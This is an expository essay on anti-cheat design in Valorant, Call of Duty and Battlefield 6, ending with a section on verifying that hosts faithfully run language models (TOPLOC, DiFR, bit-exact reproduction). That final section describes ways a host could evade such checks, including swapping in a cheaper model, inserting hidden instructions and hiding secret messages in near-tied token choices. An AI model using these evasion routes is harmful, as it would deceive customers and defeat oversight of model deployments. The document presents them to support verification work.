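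The shooter's client may already have shown a hit, but the target dies only if the server's calculation confirms it. Once the server has marked a player as dead, it rejects any later shots from her, including those she fired before her screen showed her death.

The server takes one fact from the client here, the moment the client was displaying, so Riot limits how far back the server will rewind. Without a limit, deWet and Straily point out, a player with a 500-millisecond delay could kill someone who had reached cover half a second earlier.

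### The cost of repeating every match

Valorant's server runs 128 steps a second, which leaves 7.8 milliseconds for each step. A match that used all of that time would occupy an entire processor core, which Riot considered too expensive for a free game. Randall explains in *VALORANT's 128-Tick Servers* that Riot needed to fit more than three matches on each core. After setting aside 10 percent for other software, Riot had 2.34 milliseconds per step for each match, but the early version took 50 milliseconds.

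Riot saved much of this time by leaving out work that could not affect the result. The server doesn't draw graphics, for instance, but it does have to work out each character's pose, because a shot at the head should count only if the head was there. According to Reid, this could take 0.1 milliseconds per character, so posing all ten in every step would have used nearly 40 percent of the time available. Riot turned off the calculation while players are buying weapons and nobody can be hurt. For the rest of the match, the server stores the information it would need to reconstruct a pose and does the full calculation only for characters that a shot might have hit. The average time spent on poses fell to 0.3 milliseconds per step.

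In August 2022, one line of code in an upgrade to the Unreal software made the server send far more updates than necessary. Ordinary matches slowed down noticeably, and test matches with 22 connected clients, the number in a tournament broadcast, became unplayable. Cheney recounts in *How We Got to the Best-Performing VALORANT Servers Since Launch* that Riot's engineers took a week to find the line. After further improvements, more than 99.3 percent of steps finished on time.

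### Fog of War

Recomputing play does not stop a wallhack, a program that shows opponents through walls, so Riot also withholds opponents' positions. Paul Chamberlain, then Valorant's anti-cheat lead, adapted the idea from Riot's older game League of Legends and kept the name Fog of War.

In his first prototype, the server traced a straight line between each player's viewpoint and the centre of every other character and object before sending an update. If a wall blocked the line, the server stopped sending the position of that character or object and instructed the client to hide it. Once the line was clear again, the server sent whatever the client had missed.

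This failed at corners, where a door frame can block the line to an opponent's centre but leave a shoulder in view. Opponents stayed invisible or suddenly appeared in the open. Chamberlain tried ten lines per character: eight to the corners of a box around the body, one to the centre and one to the eyes. A visible part of the body could still fall between the lines, and the server would have had to trace thousands of lines in every step.

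Even a perfect check would have been too late, because the position took time to reach the player's computer. Chamberlain therefore extended the box by the character's velocity multiplied by a look-ahead time longer than the expected network delay. If an opponent runs at 5 metres a second and the look-ahead is 100 milliseconds, the box reaches half a metre ahead of him. The server starts sending his position when the front of the box comes into view, a tenth of a second before he comes into view himself.

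The remaining problem was that the lines were slow and still missed things. Chamberlain's colleagues noticed that the client already used a method for a similar task, to avoid drawing objects hidden behind walls. Before anyone plays, a program divides the map into small cells and records in a table, for every pair of cells, whether any part of one is visible from any part of the other. During a match, if the player is in cell 12 and the opponent is in cell 40, the server only has to look up that pair. Because the table treats a whole cell as visible when any part of it is, the server tends to err by sending a position that the player doesn't need yet, which is better for honest players than an opponent who appears too late.

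The prototype used half of the server's time in each step. A ten-player match needed more than 350 visibility checks per step, and before the table was added, the server could run only about 64 steps a second instead of 128. With the table and other savings, such as not checking a weapon separately from the person carrying it, Fog of War took less than 2 percent of the server's time. Chamberlain adds that Fog of War makes the server faster overall because the server sends fewer messages.

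Withholding information also broke parts of the game that relied on every client receiving everything. If an opponent began defusing the bomb out of sight, the player's client never received the message that he had started. If the player then came around the corner, he saw the opponent standing normally, although on the server the opponent was in the defusing pose. Riot's engineers built a general way for clients to catch up on actions already in progress. Chamberlain credits starting early, before much of the game existed. Bishop Fox judged that StarCraft II would need to be almost completely rebuilt, which suggests that withholding information is much harder to add later.

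A fault in Fog of War could easily go unnoticed, since honest players do not see the positions their computers receive. Chamberlain tested it by writing his own wallhacks. He also had the server record the result of every visibility check in real matches. The records showed that clients were receiving the position of one character, Jett, for unusually long periods. This happened because one of her abilities had left a sound playing in an inaudible loop. This telemetry came from Riot's own server, so Chamberlain did not have to worry that players had altered it.

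### The head start around a corner

Client-side prediction gives the moving player an advantage. When a player comes around a corner, her client shows her the view right away. The opponent watching that corner sees her only after her move has reached him through the server. Players call this peeker's advantage.

deWet and Straily calculate how much faster the opponent must react to win the fight. His shot has to reach the server before hers. Her movement and her shot both travel from her computer to the server, so that delay cancels out. What remains is his own round trip to the server, plus the time that data spends waiting and being processed at each end. They estimate this at two steps on the server and three frames on his client, where a frame is one picture on the screen:

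*head start = round trip + 2 server steps + 3 client frames*

Riot's starting figure of about 141 milliseconds fits a round trip of 60 milliseconds, a server running 64 steps a second and a screen showing 60 frames a second.

| Server steps and client frames per second | Round trip | 2 server steps | 3 client frames | Head start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 steps, 60 frames | 60 ms | 31.3 ms | 50 ms | about 141 ms |
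| 128 steps, 60 frames | 35 ms | 15.6 ms | 50 ms | about 101 ms |
| 128 steps, 144 frames | 35 ms | 15.6 ms | 20.8 ms | about 71 ms |

The best case halves the head start, but about 29 of the 70 milliseconds saved come from a faster computer and screen, which the player has to buy. Michaelides and Bellalta (2026), in *Demystifying the Peeker's Advantage in Multiplayer First-Person Shooter Games*, also found in simulations that frame rate mattered most. Network delay had little effect in their simulations, whereas Riot's formula counts every millisecond of it.

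A simpler calculation by Straily, in *On Peeker's Advantage & Ranked*, counts fewer frames of waiting and gives an average of 40 to 70 milliseconds. That is less than a third of the 247 milliseconds he cites for human reaction time, but it can still decide a fight. When Riot tested several pairs of highly skilled, evenly matched players, a 10-millisecond change was enough to turn a 90 percent win rate for a defender with the Operator, a powerful rifle, into a 90 percent win rate for the attacker.

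Fog of War would make the head start much worse if the server waited until an opponent was visible before sending his position. He would already be around the corner, and perhaps shooting, before the other player's computer received it. The server therefore has to send the position early, and a wallhack can display it in the meantime. If the opponent stops short of the corner, the cheater has seen someone who never came into view. Chamberlain claims only that the system "drastically reduces" the time for which a wallhack can find enemy positions.

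Shorter network delays allow a shorter look-ahead. Riot built its own network links and aimed for 35-millisecond round trips for 70 percent of its players. That is well below the 100 milliseconds that Carmack thought Quake would have needed to withhold positions.

### Who moved the mouse

Valorant's server, like Quake's, receives the same view direction and button presses whether a person or a program aimed the shot. If anything, an authoritative server encourages players to use aiming programs, because it leaves little else to falsify. In *Vanguard x LoL*, the Riot anti-cheat engineer mirageofpenguins gives this explanation for why most cheaters in League of Legends now automate their input. The server there simulates the whole game, and clients can only make "requests".

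Some aiming programs do not need to read the game's memory. They find an opponent's outline in the picture on the screen and move the mouse towards it. In *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record*, the same engineer, writing under his own name, Koskinas, reports that such programs were especially popular in Brazil. Over the 2024 holidays, when Riot could not release updates, the share of ranked Valorant matches there with a cheater briefly reached 10 percent. The worldwide share then fell back below 1 percent.

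The server's records can still provide statistical evidence of cheating. mirageofpenguins estimates that the best models identify 30 to 50 percent of aiming cheats from players' input alone, but that programs that only reveal hidden information are "almost totally undetectable" this way.

*XGUARDIAN* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) reports better results for another shooting game, Counter-Strike 2. The system uses server recordings to examine how a player's aim moved around the time of each kill. In data from 5,486 players, it caught up to 90.7 percent of cheaters and wrongly flagged 4.1 percent of honest players. At those rates, if 100 out of 10,000 players were cheating, it would catch about 91 of them and flag about 406 honest players. It also marks the suspicious moments in each match so that a person can review them before anyone is banned.

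Chamberlain's *VALORANT Anti-Cheat* describes two server-side measures, Fog of War and server-controlled movement, as Riot's first layer of defence, followed by Vanguard, a program that runs on the player's computer.

### Three conditions for recomputing play

Riot's engineers do not set out general conditions for their design, but on my reading it worked because of three features of the game.

**The client sends every input to the server.** A player can affect a match only through a few keys and the mouse, so the input for each step fits in a small message. When a message is missing, the server guesses the input and treats that guess as official, so its record of the match has no gaps.

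**The server can repeat the computation with little processing power and get the same answer.** A match uses about a third of a processor core, because movement and hits are a small part of what a client computes. The shared rules and fixed steps keep an honest client's results close to the server's. If they often differed, the server would have to keep correcting honest players or allow a margin that cheaters could exploit.

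**An action counts in the game only if it passes through the server.** An altered client can show its owner a kill, but the opponent is still alive for everyone else. Riot can keep the client's false report from affecting the match without proving it false or even noticing it. The cheats that still work reach the server as permitted inputs, such as a shot aimed by a program or a well-timed retreat from an opponent the player should not have been able to see.

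## Hardware checks on players' computers in Call of Duty, Battlefield and Valorant

Even a server like Valorant's cannot fully prevent aim bots and wallhacks, which mostly run on the player's own computer. Game companies therefore check players' computers for these cheats, using Vanguard for Valorant, Ricochet for Activision's Call of Duty and Javelin for Battlefield 6, which Electronic Arts (EA) publishes.

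The companies are also still improving their servers. For its October 2026 game, Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 4, Activision adopted Valorant's approach of withholding the positions of hidden opponents. Silva reports in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 4 gets new anti-cheat upgrades* that the developers built extra layers into every map to help the server work out which opponents a player can't see.

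All three anti-cheat programs use a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, with access to all of the computer's memory and devices. The driver can still miss a cheat that started before it. Mohamed, a member of Riot's anti-cheat team, explains that a PC has no restrictions when it powers on and then loads its software in a chain. Software that loads earlier can usually manipulate software that loads later, and Windows loads near the end. The companies therefore want evidence of what the PC loaded before their own software started.

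### How a PC reports what it loaded

When a computer starts, the first software to run is the firmware, which is stored on the motherboard. If Secure Boot is on, the firmware starts an operating system's loader only if the loader is signed with a key on the firmware's list of trusted keys. But the player can turn Secure Boot off, and if a game checks the setting through Windows, a cheat may already control the software that reports it.

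The Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, makes that answer harder to falsify. It is a small security chip, or an equivalent function inside the processor, with private keys that other software cannot read. Games ask for version 2.0. The TPM does not block anything itself, but it keeps a record of the start-up and can sign it:

1. Before the firmware hands control to the next program, it computes a digest of that program and sends the digest to the TPM. It also records settings, such as whether Secure Boot is on.
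2. The TPM combines each new digest with the value already in one of its registers: *new value = digest(old value, new digest)*. Software can add to a start-up register but can't set it to a value of its choice. Only a restart clears it.
3. The loader does the same for the Windows kernel, and the kernel for the first drivers. The PC also keeps a readable log of every entry.
4. A distant server sends the PC a fresh random number. The TPM signs that number together with its register values.
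5. The server checks the signature, and uses a certificate that leads back to the chip's manufacturer to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. It then repeats the calculation in step 2 for every entry in the log. If the results match the signed values, nobody has altered the log, and the server can decide whether the programs and settings in it are acceptable.

If a cheat loads between the firmware and the Windows loader, the firmware has already sent the cheat's digest to the TPM by the time the cheat runs, and that digest affects every later value of the register. The cheat could delete its own line from the log, but then the value computed from the log would no longer match the one the TPM signed.

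The random string that a Slashdot reader proposed for Quake failed because any player with a genuine copy of the game could work out the right answer. With a TPM, the answer must also be signed with a key that the player doesn't have.

### What the signature leaves open

With a valid signature, the server can check what the PC loaded while starting Windows, provided that the firmware recorded the first steps correctly. The server learns very little about what happened afterwards. If the owner starts an aiming program an hour after the PC passes the check, the signature is still genuine. Requesting a new one may not help, because the start-up registers will contain the same values.

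The log also identifies programs but does not show whether they have flaws. A cheat could exploit a weakness in a driver that every server accepts, and the driver's digest would still be correct. The same limits apply to the signed statements that some AI processors can produce.

### Call of Duty's move to Microsoft's servers

A game company can have the final check done on the player's PC or send the evidence elsewhere to be checked. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) for September compares the two. In local attestation, the PC checks itself and reports the result, and a cheat can sometimes fake a passing result. In remote attestation, an outside authority checks the evidence, and for Call of Duty that authority is Microsoft. Local attestation uses better hardware than Habitat had, but it still trusts the player's computer, which Habitat's designers warned against.

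Activision tightened its requirements in stages. In September 2025, its older games still showed players a message asking them to turn on their TPMs. In October, Activision made TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot compulsory for the public test of Black Ops 7, and planned to add Microsoft's remote check when the game came out on 14 November. It extended the hardware requirement to Warzone, its free game, in December. For the ranked mode that opened in 2026, it added a stronger check through Microsoft Azure Attestation.

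Later that year, in the game's fourth season, Activision began placing players whose PCs fail that check in a separate matchmaking pool. They can play only Nuketown 24/7 in Black Ops 7 and Battle Royale Casual in Warzone, and are never matched with console players or anyone whose PC has passed. If one member of a party fails, the whole party is restricted. Activision says it offers so few modes because the pool is small and matches would be hard to fill if there were more.

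The separate pool lets Activision act on a failed check without deciding whether the player is a cheater, since an honest player's PC can also fail. Some versions of AMD's TPM software return an error during attestation even when the computer's own tools show that the TPM is on. The owner has to update the motherboard's firmware to fix this, but in September 2025 some manufacturers had not yet released the update. Activision reports such faults to the manufacturers but can't fix them itself. Until the firmware is updated, an honest player with a faulty TPM has to play in the same pool as any cheaters who failed the check.

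It is hard to tell how much the remote check has achieved. Activision had scheduled remote attestation for the November launch, so the results of the October test are little evidence of its effect. Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025) reported that nearly 99 percent of matches in that test were free of cheaters, and that the median time to detect a cheater was under three matches. In the October announcement, Activision also promised that nobody would be able to bypass or spoof the protections. In December it made the more defensible claim that false information becomes "significantly harder" to send.

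### Motherboards that reported a protection they lacked

Remote attestation still depends on the firmware to report the machine's state correctly. In December 2025, Riot disclosed that some firmware had been reporting an important part of that state incorrectly.

Some cheaters install a card that reads the PC's memory without going through the processor or Windows. A component called the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) can restrict which memory the card can reach. The firmware is supposed to set up the IOMMU before Windows loads and then signal to Windows that the protection is active.

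On some motherboards, the firmware sent that message without setting up the IOMMU correctly. The CERT Coordination Center's notice, *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025), lists ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI as affected manufacturers. It credits Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot with the discovery. For a short time after power-on, a card could read or change the memory of an affected PC. A cheat could therefore be in place before Vanguard started, even though the settings screen showed the protection as switched on.

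The false report came from a firmware fault, and a cheater could benefit from it without forging anything. A TPM would not have corrected the report, because the chip signs the record it receives, and its signature is valid even if an entry is mistaken.

Gigabyte rated the flaw as medium severity, 6.8 out of 10, in a scoring system that factors in whether an attacker needs physical access to the machine. That requirement makes an attack less of a concern for an office computer in a locked building than for a gaming computer, where the likely attacker owns the machine and can open the case at any time. The operator of an AI model has much the same access to its own servers.

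The manufacturers released corrected firmware, and Riot began to block some Valorant accounts with suspicious hardware behaviour or unusual statistics until their owners installed it. Mohamed stresses that a block means the PC's configuration is too similar to those that cheaters use, not necessarily that Riot suspects the player. Riot was also considering requiring the update for everyone in Valorant's top ranks.

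Mohamed argues that if the flaw had gone unnoticed, it would have made every existing defence against memory-reading cards useless, including those of other companies. That may well have been possible, but Riot gives no figure for how many cheaters had used the flaw.

### Imitation TPMs in Battlefield 6

EA publishes more numbers than Activision or Riot. Its main measure is the Match Infection Rate, the percentage of matches with at least one confirmed or suspected cheater. EA said in a forum post that the rate averaged about 2 percent in the week after Battlefield 6 launched in October 2025.

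When EA began publishing the rate, some players asked how EA could count cheaters it had not caught. PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* called the question valid. EA's *Battlefield 6 - Anticheat Metrics - January* (2026) answers that the rate includes players EA suspects on evidence too weak for a ban, such as reports from other players or footage on social media. EA also revises old figures as its evidence improves. For example, it lowered the rate for 31 December from 3.09 to 2.28 percent a month later.

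Including suspects only partly solves the problem, because the count still misses cheaters who arouse no suspicion. It also means that the rate can rise when detection improves. In January the rate rose from 2.38 to 3.60 percent, and EA attributed this partly to its new ability to detect six cheats designed to be inconspicuous.

The clearest test of new checks came in May. EA's *Battlefield 6 - Anticheat Metrics - May* (2026) reports that EA had held several of them back for the start of its first ranked season on 12 May. The rate began the month at 4.81 percent, peaked at 5.61 percent on 11 May, and fell 44 percent from that peak to 3.14 percent by 19 May. EA then saw most cheat developers start imitating a compliant TPM, which bypassed some of the new checks. By the end of the month the rate was back up to 5.09 percent, a figure EA later revised to 5.52 percent.

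The imitations were not new, and EA had knowingly tolerated them. Some manufacturers had not implemented the TPM properly on their motherboards, so a strict check would have locked out honest owners. The events of May show how quickly cheaters start using an exception that a company has made for honest players, but they don't show that cheaters can defeat a strictly enforced TPM check.

EA decided to end the exception, which affected about 1.24 percent of active accounts. It had concluded that most of these accounts belonged to players who were cheating or faking compliance, but that some belonged to honest players who still needed new firmware, so it displayed warnings for several weeks first. In its June report, EA accepted that this delay would let the infection rate rise. Strict enforcement began at the end of August.

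| Month in 2026 | Start | Highs and lows | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | 4.81% | 5.61% on 11 May, 3.14% on 19 May | 5.09%, later 5.52% |
| June | 5.52% | 6.37% on 11 June, 5.88% on 24 June | 6.59% |
| July (new definition) | 4.62% | 5.74% on 13–15 July | 4.76% |
| August | 4.64% | 2.89% on 25 August | 3.24% |
| September | 3.51% | 3.64% on 2 September, 3.27% on 10 September | 3.41% |

The figures from July onwards are not comparable with the earlier ones, because EA changed the definition. EA had noticed the rate rising without a matching change in the cheating groups it watches, and the cause was reports against highly skilled players, especially those who spend most of their time in vehicles. EA's *Battlefield 6 - Anticheat Update - Season 4* (2026) explains that the measure now excludes players who are reported over a long period but never trigger any other signal and repeatedly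 pass a manual review. This change alone reduced the figure for the end of June from 6.59 to 4.62 percent, according to Kicevski (2026) in *Battlefield 6's July Anti-Cheat Rate Peaked at 5.74%*.

EA expected strict enforcement to have "a good positive impact", but the published figures don't clearly show one. *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* (Kicevski, 2026) dates the lowest rate to 25 August, three days before EA announced that enforcement was starting. In September the rate stayed slightly above that low. The weeks of warnings may have driven some cheaters away early, and the rate might otherwise have risen. EA also added other detections during the season and credited them with steadying the rate, so nobody outside the company can separate the effects.

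EA's other totals are even harder to interpret. *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026) reports about twice as many blocked attempts for September as for May. The increase could mean either that more people tried to cheat or that Javelin stopped a larger share of attempts. EA also listed 107 of the 111 cheat programs, sellers and communities it tracks as disrupted, but a single notice that a cheat had been detected is enough for EA to count one as disrupted.

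### Judging players by how they play

Companies can also look for cheating in the gameplay data that reaches their servers. This method does not depend on a truthful report about the player's machine.

Activision uses this approach against devices such as the Cronus Zen, which alter a player's inputs to steady the aim or cancel a gun's recoil. Ricochet analyses the timing and consistency of the inputs, and looks for precision that a person could not achieve with an ordinary mouse or controller. Looking for particular hardware is not enough, because the devices are built to hide and can change their settings. Activision reports that nearly two-thirds of the players it temporarily banned for using these devices came back without them.

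Activision trained a model on millions of hours of Black Ops 6 play to detect ordinary aim bots by distinguishing human aim from a program's. It has another system for detecting players who use cheats to see through walls, but has not published error rates for either.

Behavioural detection also catches cases that a hardware check would miss. EA's update for the third season of Battlefield 6 describes automated accounts that play through cloud-gaming services, which run the game in a data centre and send the customer only the picture. These services hide the devices and software that control the accounts. The data-centre computer would presumably pass a hardware check, so EA built new models to identify the automated accounts.

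The drawback is that exceptional players can look like cheats, as Carmack predicted in 1999. In September 2026 Ricochet banned FormaL, a professional player, during a public test of a new Call of Duty game. His team complained that he was banned for playing too well. In *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player Ban*, Parreno (2026) quotes Activision's explanation that separate detections had overlapped unusually. Activision quickly lifted the ban, but Parreno asks whether a player without an audience would have been so lucky. EA says it never punishes a player on reports alone. It found one account that had reported virtually everyone in all of its matches.

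Some companies use the two kinds of evidence together. Riot uses unusual statistics to help decide which players must update their firmware. EA is considering something similar for two Windows features, VBS and HVCI, which isolate part of the computer's memory and check code before it can run in the kernel. Battlefield 6 has officially required both since launch, but EA has not enforced the rule. It may enforce it only in ranked play or tournaments, or for players whose activity looks suspicious, such as those with missing or false telemetry. This would spare most honest players the inconvenience but exempt cheaters who had avoided suspicion.

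Neither kind of evidence lets a company vouch for a player's future conduct. EA will sometimes publicly confirm that a ban was correct, but it refuses to declare anyone honest. A player who has never cheated could start the same day, or someone else could take over the account.

### Objections to the checks

A kernel driver could in principle read anything on the player's computer, including private files unrelated to the game. When Activision announced its driver in 2021, it said the driver would run only while the game was open and would monitor only activity related to the game. That limits the intrusion, but players can't see how the driver works, so they have to take Activision's word for what it does.

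Kernel drivers can also cause faults. PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6's Javelin anti-cheat stopped over 580,000 cheating attempts* reports that some players could not start Battlefield 6 while Vanguard was running. EA traced a rise in crashes to a conflict between its anti-cheat software, a test version of Windows and the low-level code in some processors. It worked with Microsoft and Intel to resolve the conflict.

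Anti-cheat drivers are also a security risk. EA prohibits other companies' tools partly because attackers exploit weaknesses in drivers, especially those of trusted programs that many people use. That reasoning is sound, and it applies equally to an anti-cheat driver installed on millions of PCs.

Some players with disabilities use devices or software to change how their controls work, and the companies prohibit several of these products. Activision calls devices like the Cronus Zen cheating tools that "masquerade as accessibility devices" and points to the options in its games. EA acknowledges that some people use prohibited products for accessibility and names permitted alternatives, such as the Xbox Adaptive Controller and Sony's Access Controller. These help if they do what the player needs.

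Players with old firmware have complained that Call of Duty rejects PCs that other games accept. Activision replies that local attestation may let older firmware through but does not provide the security the company wants.

Linux users are less likely to be able to fix the problem with an update. EA blocked Linux from another of its shooters, Apex Legends, in 2024, saying that cheats on Linux were harder to detect and that it had weighed the honest players it would exclude against the health of the game. Linux PCs can also use Secure Boot and a TPM, but their owners can modify and compile their own kernels. A server can accept only start-up records it recognises, and it won't recognise the record of a kernel somebody compiled at home.

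## Recomputing a language model's work to check a host

Valorant's server calculates whether a shot hit instead of relying on the client's report. Anyone with a copy of a language model's weights can check a host in a similar way, by running the model on a prompt the host received and comparing the result with the host's answer. If the host secretly used a smaller model, or added an instruction to recommend a sponsor's product, the two should differ.

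A customer can recompute an open-weight model's outputs without the developer's help. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that customers of a closed model can't do this because they don't have the weights. The developer has them, but it can rerun only the prompts that the operator lets it see.

Valorant's server computes every result before it takes effect, whereas a checker usually repeats only a sample of a host's work, after the customers have received their answers. Each check is faster than generating the original answer. A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, but the checker already has the finished answer and can process all of its tokens together. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports a speedup of up to 100 times, while *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports 3 to 5 times in practice.

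### Why two honest runs differ

A computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits might have to add 100 and four copies of 0.4. If it starts with 100, the first step gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100. The same thing happens three more times, so the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, and adding 100 gives 101.6, which it rounds to 102.

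Suppose this total is a model's score for the word "yes", and "no" scores 101. A machine that adds in the first order answers "no", and one that adds in the second order answers "yes". Each later word depends on the words before it, so the two answers may end up with little in common, even though neither machine is faulty.

Real models add up thousands of numbers at a time, and the graphics processors (GPUs) that run them split each sum into parts. How they split it depends on the type of GPU, the software version, the number of GPUs sharing the work and the size of the batch, which is the group of customers' requests that a GPU handles together. A busy host forms larger batches than a quiet one. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab found that changes in batch size are the main reason hosted models give different answers to the same prompt (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company ran one prompt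 through a Qwen model 1,000 times, on settings that should always produce the same answer, and got 80 different answers.

Long answers are the most likely to diverge. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, summarise earlier tests in which models that reason at length diverged on practically every problem within about 100 tokens. Where the answers diverged, the two most likely tokens were a fraction of a percent apart. In their own tests, Cooper and colleagues also found a cause unrelated to rounding. The standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date into the prompt, so when the tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 percent of prompts appeared to diverge.

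Hosts also add randomness on purpose. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually draws one at random, favouring tokens with high scores. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token, and at temperature zero it always picks the one with the highest score. At any other temperature, an honest host and an honest checker will produce different answers unless they use the same random numbers.

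### TOPLOC: comparing activations

TOPLOC avoids the random choice of words by comparing activations, the numbers inside the model. Ong and colleagues at Prime Intellect designed it for networks in which one host earns money by running an open model and another checks the work. The checker takes the first host's answer as given, runs the model over it, and checks whether the activations match.

Sending all the activations of the model's last layer would take 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens of a small Llama model. TOPLOC reduces this to a fingerprint of 258 bytes:

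1. Every 32 tokens, the host's software picks out the 128 largest activations in the last layer. Small activations are unreliable, because they often come from two large numbers that nearly cancel out, so that only the rounding error is left. Large ones hardly change.
2. The software fits a curve through the positions and values of these 128 activations, and sends only the numbers that define the curve.
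3. The checker runs the model on the prompt and answer, and finds its own 128 largest activations. It reads the host's values off the curve at those positions and compares them with its own.

With only two activations, the curve would be a straight line. If the largest are 10 at position 3 and 18 at position 7, both lie on *value = 2 × position + 4*, so the host can send only the 2 and the 4. A checker whose largest activations are at positions 3 and 7 can then calculate 10 and 18 from the line. The real method does the same with whole-number arithmetic, so the curve itself introduces no rounding.

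Ong and colleagues tested whether the method could tell apart four models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and answers of 2,048 tokens. The method accepted every honest answer and rejected every answer from the wrong model. It also rejected every answer when the host had added a hidden instruction, such as one to advertise a vitamin supplement, avoid discussing homelessness, or praise tacos. Changing the type of GPU or the software for one of the main calculations caused no false alarms.

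The perfect score is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because Ong and colleagues chose the limits for an acceptable difference after looking at the errors in some of these same tests. The limits did leave some room, since the average difference in the digits of honest activations never exceeded 6.3 units and the limit was 10.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. Hosts often save money by storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, and Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between the two. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single set of limits fails to detect this kind of change. A customer might be able to make an honest host fail the check by searching for prompts that produce unusually large rounding errors.

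A more basic gap is that a host could write the answer with a cheaper model, run the genuine model over the finished text, and send a valid fingerprint. The fingerprint shows only that the genuine model processed the text. Karvonen and colleagues argue that a host gains little this way, since it still has to run the genuine model. But the host can process the finished text all at once, as the checker does, which by their own estimate is several times faster than writing it, so the host may still save money.

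### DiFR: comparing words under a shared seed

DiFR closes this gap by checking the random choice as well. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to catch mistakes as much as fraud. One of their examples is a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens, and some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

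In the main version of the method, Token-DiFR, the host and the checker generate their random numbers from the same starting value, called a seed, as the players' computers did in Age of Empires. The host sends only the answer, but it must draw tokens by a known procedure and let the customer set the seed.

Most hosting software chooses each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and picking the highest total. Suppose the checker's scores for the next word are 5.0 for "river", 4.6 for "lake" and 1.0 for "spoon", and the seed gives the random numbers 0.45, 0.9 and 0.4. The totals are 5.45, 5.5 and 1.4, so the checker expects "lake". The checker then measures how far the total for the host's word falls below the highest total. The gap is zero for "lake", 0.05 for "river" and 4.1 for "spoon". Rounding could explain a gap of 0.05, but hardly one of 4.1. Token-DiFR caps the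 largest gaps, then averages the gaps over many tokens.

In honest runs, over 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly. But a host that has made a small change also produces mostly the same tokens, so the checker needs many tokens to tell the two apart.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models on 2,000 prompts. To measure how much honest hosts vary, they changed the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the hosting software. Then they made deliberate changes, such as storing the weights in 4 bits, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or using the wrong seed. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. The scores count only cut-offs at which at most 1 percent of honest samples fail. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

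| Change by the host | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8-bit working memory | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's summary gives a score above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights at 300 tokens, but that score was calculated without a limit on false alarms. Token-DiFR did not detect the temperature change because the checker had to allow for different GPUs. When the checker used the same hardware and software as the host, Token-DiFR detected the change within a few thousand tokens.

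Someone also has to decide which differences to accept from an honest host. On this model, one widely used piece of hosting software differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit memory did, even though the software was set up correctly. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main definition of an honest host.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, has the host send fingerprints, as TOPLOC does. The host multiplies the thousands of activations for a token by a table of random numbers that both sides know, which reduces them to a handful of numbers. The checker does the same and measures the distance between the two results. This method works without a shared seed and needs far fewer tokens. On the same strict measure, it scored 0.99 for 4-bit weights with two tokens and 1.00 with four. It also sent 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. But like TOPLOC,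 it doesn't check how the host chose the words.

At temperature zero there is no random choice, so a customer can use Token-DiFR on any host of an open model without the host's cooperation. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested about 500,000 tokens from each of five companies offering the same small Llama model. Groq's answers were close to those of the unaltered model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template with different standard instructions, which probably accounts for much of their difference.

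A dishonest host could pass an audit done at temperature zero by running the genuine model for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for the rest. If the host and the checker share random seeds, the checker can use ordinary customers' requests instead. The 2026 conference version of *DiFR* emphasises that the checker can then check any logged request afterwards.

### Reproducing the host's rounding exactly

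TOPLOC and DiFR both tolerate small differences, so a determined host could encode a secret message in its choice between nearly equal tokens, or slip unreported requests into a batch. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers rival governments that have agreed to limit AI development but don't trust each other's data centres. Cankaya proposes reproducing the host's calculation to the last bit, so that any difference counts as a failure.

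This is possible because most of the apparent noise isn't random. Cankaya ran several families of open models on ordinary hosting software and got identical results every time, as long as the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. Two separate GPUs of the same type produced exactly the same results. Other customers' requests affected an answer only by changing the batch size, not through their content.

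The exceptions came from software in which several parts of a GPU add to one running total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya traced the problem to certain programs that unpack compressed weights. It affected only some compressed models, including Kimi K2 Thinking.

The host therefore has to record the GPU type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between GPUs, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one number per step. The host also stores a short digest of an activation late in the calculation, which depends on almost all the earlier steps.

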